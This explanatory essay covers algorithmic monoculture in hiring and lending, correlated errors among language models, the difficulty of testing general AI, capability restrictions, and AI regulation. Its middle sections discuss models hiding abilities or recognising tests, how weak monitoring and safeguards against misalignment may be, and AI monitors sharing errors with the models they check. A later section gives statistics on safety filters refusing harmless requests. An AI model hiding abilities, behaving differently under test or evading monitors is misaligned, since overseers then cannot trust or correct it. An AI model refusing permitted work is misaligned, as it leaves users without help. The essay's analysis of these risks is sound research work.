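*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do worse than the people it replaces even in ordinary times, and even if it is more accurate than they are. The comparison with farming suggests instead that a shared algorithm does better in ordinary times and much worse when something unexpected happens.

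In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this result arises. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. A firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time and otherwise ranks them too low to get a job. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

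| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

A firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, the chance that one of them hires the outstanding candidate is 70%, compared with 75% if both use their own evaluators. The chance is lower because when the shared algorithm misses the candidate, neither firm has a separate evaluator who might catch the mistake.

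Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly mild conditions, this trap exists however accurate the human evaluators are. There is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off. In the example, the trap exists only if the algorithm is right between about 67% and 75% of the time. Above 75%, the firms are better off sharing it.

The losses may also be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a bound on how much welfare a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But the 50,000 people without a loan are still a problem, even if people do well on average.

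### How similar are different models' mistakes?

The lender example compares complete independence with complete agreement, and real systems fall somewhere in between. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this:

outcome homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

"Picking on the Same Person" (Bommasani et al., 2022) measures how often different systems fail the same people, divided by how often they would if their errors were independent. For example, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, independent errors would lead to 0.25% being refused by both. If 1% are actually refused by both, the measure is 4. The paper found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems adapted from one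 foundation model, and depended on the method of adaptation.

Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models wouldn't count as similar just for being right. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the models have no publicly stated connection.

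Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that is still true of today's models, competition among the leading developers gives customers less variety than they might expect from the number of brands.

The same researchers had 20 language models score real CVs against job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, the share of applicants who get no interview at all is roughly:

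| How the firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | 20% |
| All with the same language model | 75% |

Using several models therefore prevents most of the exclusion, but leaves far more than independent judgements would. Some of the 20% probably weren't suited to the job, so not all of this exclusion is a mistake.

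### Who gains from a shared system

Exclusion also matters less when the number of places is fixed. In a second simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs and every firm filled its vacancy, so monoculture affected who was hired but not how many people were.

The successful applicants liked their jobs best when all the firms used one model, because the firms then wanted the same people, who could pick from several offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applicants who had time to apply everywhere. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

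Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best when each used one of the latest models, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of models picked at random. Accuracy seems to have mattered more than variety for the firms.

This reply works well for the worry about jobs but less well for loans, because a lender that refuses a good applicant doesn't have to lend the money to someone else. A mistake shared by lenders can therefore reduce the total number of loans.

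*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It also finds that arguments about people's control over their own prospects can be made both for and against monoculture. If ten lenders share a system, an applicant who learns what it rewards can improve all ten applications at once, but so can an applicant who learns how to trick it.

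Market pressure sometimes leads identical systems to make different choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a freight market run by language models, in which prices, capacity and ratings respond to the models' choices. The models agreed extremely closely on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. Models may need this pressure more than people do. The paper also reports an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded being different, while people learned to vary theirs.

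A shared system also makes quality more uniform and fixes faster. A small lender can use the same system as a large bank, and the supplier can correct a fault for everybody at once. Suppose each lender's staff have a 30% chance of finding a serious fault within a year. If ten lenders share one system and search it independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them finds the fault, and all ten can then get the fix. If each lender has its own system with its own fault, only about three of the ten will find theirs. The shared fault does more damage at first but probably doesn't last as long.

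A bad update spreads as quickly as a good one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A supplier can reduce this risk by updating a few customers first, but the rest then wait longer for fixes.

Lenders may be able to use different models without giving up accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier findings that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. If each lender used a different one, an applicant wrongly rejected by one lender would have a better chance with another.

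### Testing a system that is meant for everything

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that nobody can test AGI the way an engineer tests a lift, against a specification of how much weight it must carry and how often. A system meant for every task has no list of what people will use it for and under what conditions, so testers have nothing definite to compare it with. Gebru and Torres therefore consider trying to build AGI inherently unsafe, and want developers to build well-defined systems for particular jobs instead.

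To be 95% confident that a system fails at a task less than once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 tries in a row without a failure. For 1,000 tasks, that is about 30 million tries. A bigger problem is that the tests have to resemble real use, and nobody can predict all the ways people will use a system that does everything.

But the user's job can be well defined even if the model isn't. A lender can test a general model on past applications as it would test a specialized one, count the applicants it wrongly rejects, and restrict it to that task. So the argument is strong against releasing a system for any purpose its users can think of, but much weaker against using a general model for one job.

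Developers who do release general models can reply that they don't have to test everything. They test for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and monitor what the models do in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies this approach to the danger that a model has harmful aims its developers didn't intend. The argument combines several claims, including these:

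- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- A severe unknown fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- If a fault is known, or appears only in certain situations, safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes will probably prevent a catastrophe.
- The threats considered in the argument cover enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

Gebru and Torres's objection applies again to the last claim. Testers can check each threat on a list, but no test can show that the list is complete. Anthropic acknowledges some related limitations. Its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and faults that appear only in certain situations may be harder to find than it expects.

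METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

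The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their main reason for agreeing is not very reassuring, because it gets weaker as models become more capable.

METR had much more access for a second review, about the danger that AI speeds up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It was hard to tell whether they had, even though Anthropic had chosen in advance to watch this ability.

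Using AI to check AI can bring back the problem of shared errors. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. The effect was especially large for models from the same company. The experiment tested quiz questions, not dangerous behaviour, but it gives developers a reason not to rely only on their own models as monitors.

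*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors may be more sceptical than the developers, but they will find it just as hard to decide what to test.

### Releasing some skills and not others

If a test reveals a dangerous skill, the developer of a general model can't easily leave that skill out. The ability to find a security flaw helps both a company that wants to fix it and a thief who wants to exploit it.

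In July 2026, for example, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two attacks that researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

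The next discovery was more dangerous. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, researchers at the two companies were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards so that their models, including the ones they use internally, don't help anyone develop new attacks.

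The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. But cryptography is a kind of monoculture, since much of the internet depends on a few methods. Experts all over the world try to break these methods, so the ones that survive earn trust, but everybody has to replace a method that fails. A replacement already exists that uses different mathematics and doesn't have the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to it over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

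#### Restricting by user or by topic

A developer can limit who uses a skill. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI decided to release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

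A developer can also restrict a topic for everyone, as Anthropic did when it had an older model answer some of the biology questions sent to Fable 5. But most people who ask about a dangerous topic are harmless. Suppose that one in 10,000 cybersecurity requests is malicious, and that a filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 2% of the others. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 200 harmless requests for every malicious one.

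Choosing trusted users avoids most of those wrong refusals, but someone has to decide who is trusted. This approach also gives a few people exclusive access to the strongest abilities, which is one of the conditions that could make a coup easier.

Neither restriction affects models from other developers, and users can usually remove safeguards from models whose weights they can download. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

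Restrictions therefore mostly give defenders time. Epoch AI estimates that open models have recently been about four months behind closed ones on average. If that gap applied here, open models could find similar weaknesses by about April 2027, possibly before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished replacing their cryptography. The real gap may be longer, because the models that found the weaknesses were ahead of the public ones. But many organisations will also take longer than these two companies to switch.

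A company that sold separate specialist systems would have an easier choice, since it could withhold the cryptography system and keep selling the translator. But this advantage exists only if the specialists are narrow, and those tuned from a general model usually aren't.

### What do the rules apply to?

A law about general AI has to apply to something definite, such as a model, a product or a use. Suppose a hundred companies each train one specialist model, and together the models can do everything an AGI could, although none looks dangerous alone. Most current rules and proposals would be hard to apply to this case.

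| Rule | What it mainly applies to | Would it cover the hundred specialists? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | One model with broad abilities | No, unless developers made the specialists from such a model |
| EU definition of a general-purpose AI system | A system built on a general-purpose model | Only if one of its parts is a general-purpose model |
| FRONTIER Act (US proposal) | Advanced models, which a regulator could evaluate and block | Probably not |
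| MONITOR Act (US proposal) | Advanced models, which would need approval before release | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Advanced models and their developers | Perhaps after they had caused harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US proposal) | Superintelligent AI and its "precursors" | Perhaps, if the whole network counted as one system |
| AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI's technology | No |

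#### The European Union

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. None of the hundred specialists would qualify. The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. So a product that combined all hundred specialists could serve every purpose and still not legally be a general-purpose AI system.

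The extra duties for models with "systemic risk" have a similar gap. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. If each specialist needed 10²⁴, the hundred together would need ten times the threshold, but each one would be well below it. The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, such as its abilities or its number of users, but the designation still has to apply to a particular model.

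The gap is smaller in practice. Developers make many specialists by tuning a general model, and the Act covers that general model. The router in front of the specialists might also be a general model, since it has to understand every kind of request. But the general-purpose rules would not cover a system made entirely of separate specialists.

#### The American proposals

Hashim and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

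Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

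Evaluators would probably find nothing to block among the hundred specialists unless they also tested them in combination.

One provision of the SAFE AI draft might still help, because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. A court can apply liability after the harm, even if nobody predicted which models would be dangerous together. But the victim might have to show which of the hundred models caused the harm.

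Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A rule about traits could cover a network of small models, because it doesn't depend on the size of each one. That would depend on whether a court treated the network as one system and whom it held responsible.

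Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This ban would be hard to apply to Drexler's services, because they could improve one another without any of them improving itself. To be effective, the ban would have to cover the whole research process, not just a single self-improving model. But OpenAI and other companies already use AI to speed up their research, so a ban that broad might affect most of the industry.

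#### A contract that depended on AGI

The best-known contract with terms that depended on AGI was between OpenAI and Microsoft. It originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's board decided whether AGI had arrived. That gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement.

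OpenAI and Microsoft changed their deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. An announcement of AGI therefore matters much less to either company's income. The contract also covered only OpenAI's technology, so an AGI that emerged from a hundred other companies' models would not have triggered its AGI clause.

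#### Rules about uses

Rules about particular uses can be applied without deciding which systems count as general. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring and hiring as high-risk uses, whether a company uses a specialist or a general model. New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited. Such rules would apply to many of the hundred specialists, depending on the job each one does.

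Audits, too, usually look at one company at a time. Kim, Garg and colleagues note that few studies have examined several firms sharing the same hiring algorithm, even though the law requires audits. An auditor who checked the ten lenders separately would find an error rate of 5% at each, which might be acceptable, and could miss that all ten were refusing the same people. To find that out, a regulator would have to ask every lender which model it uses and compare their decisions on the same applications.
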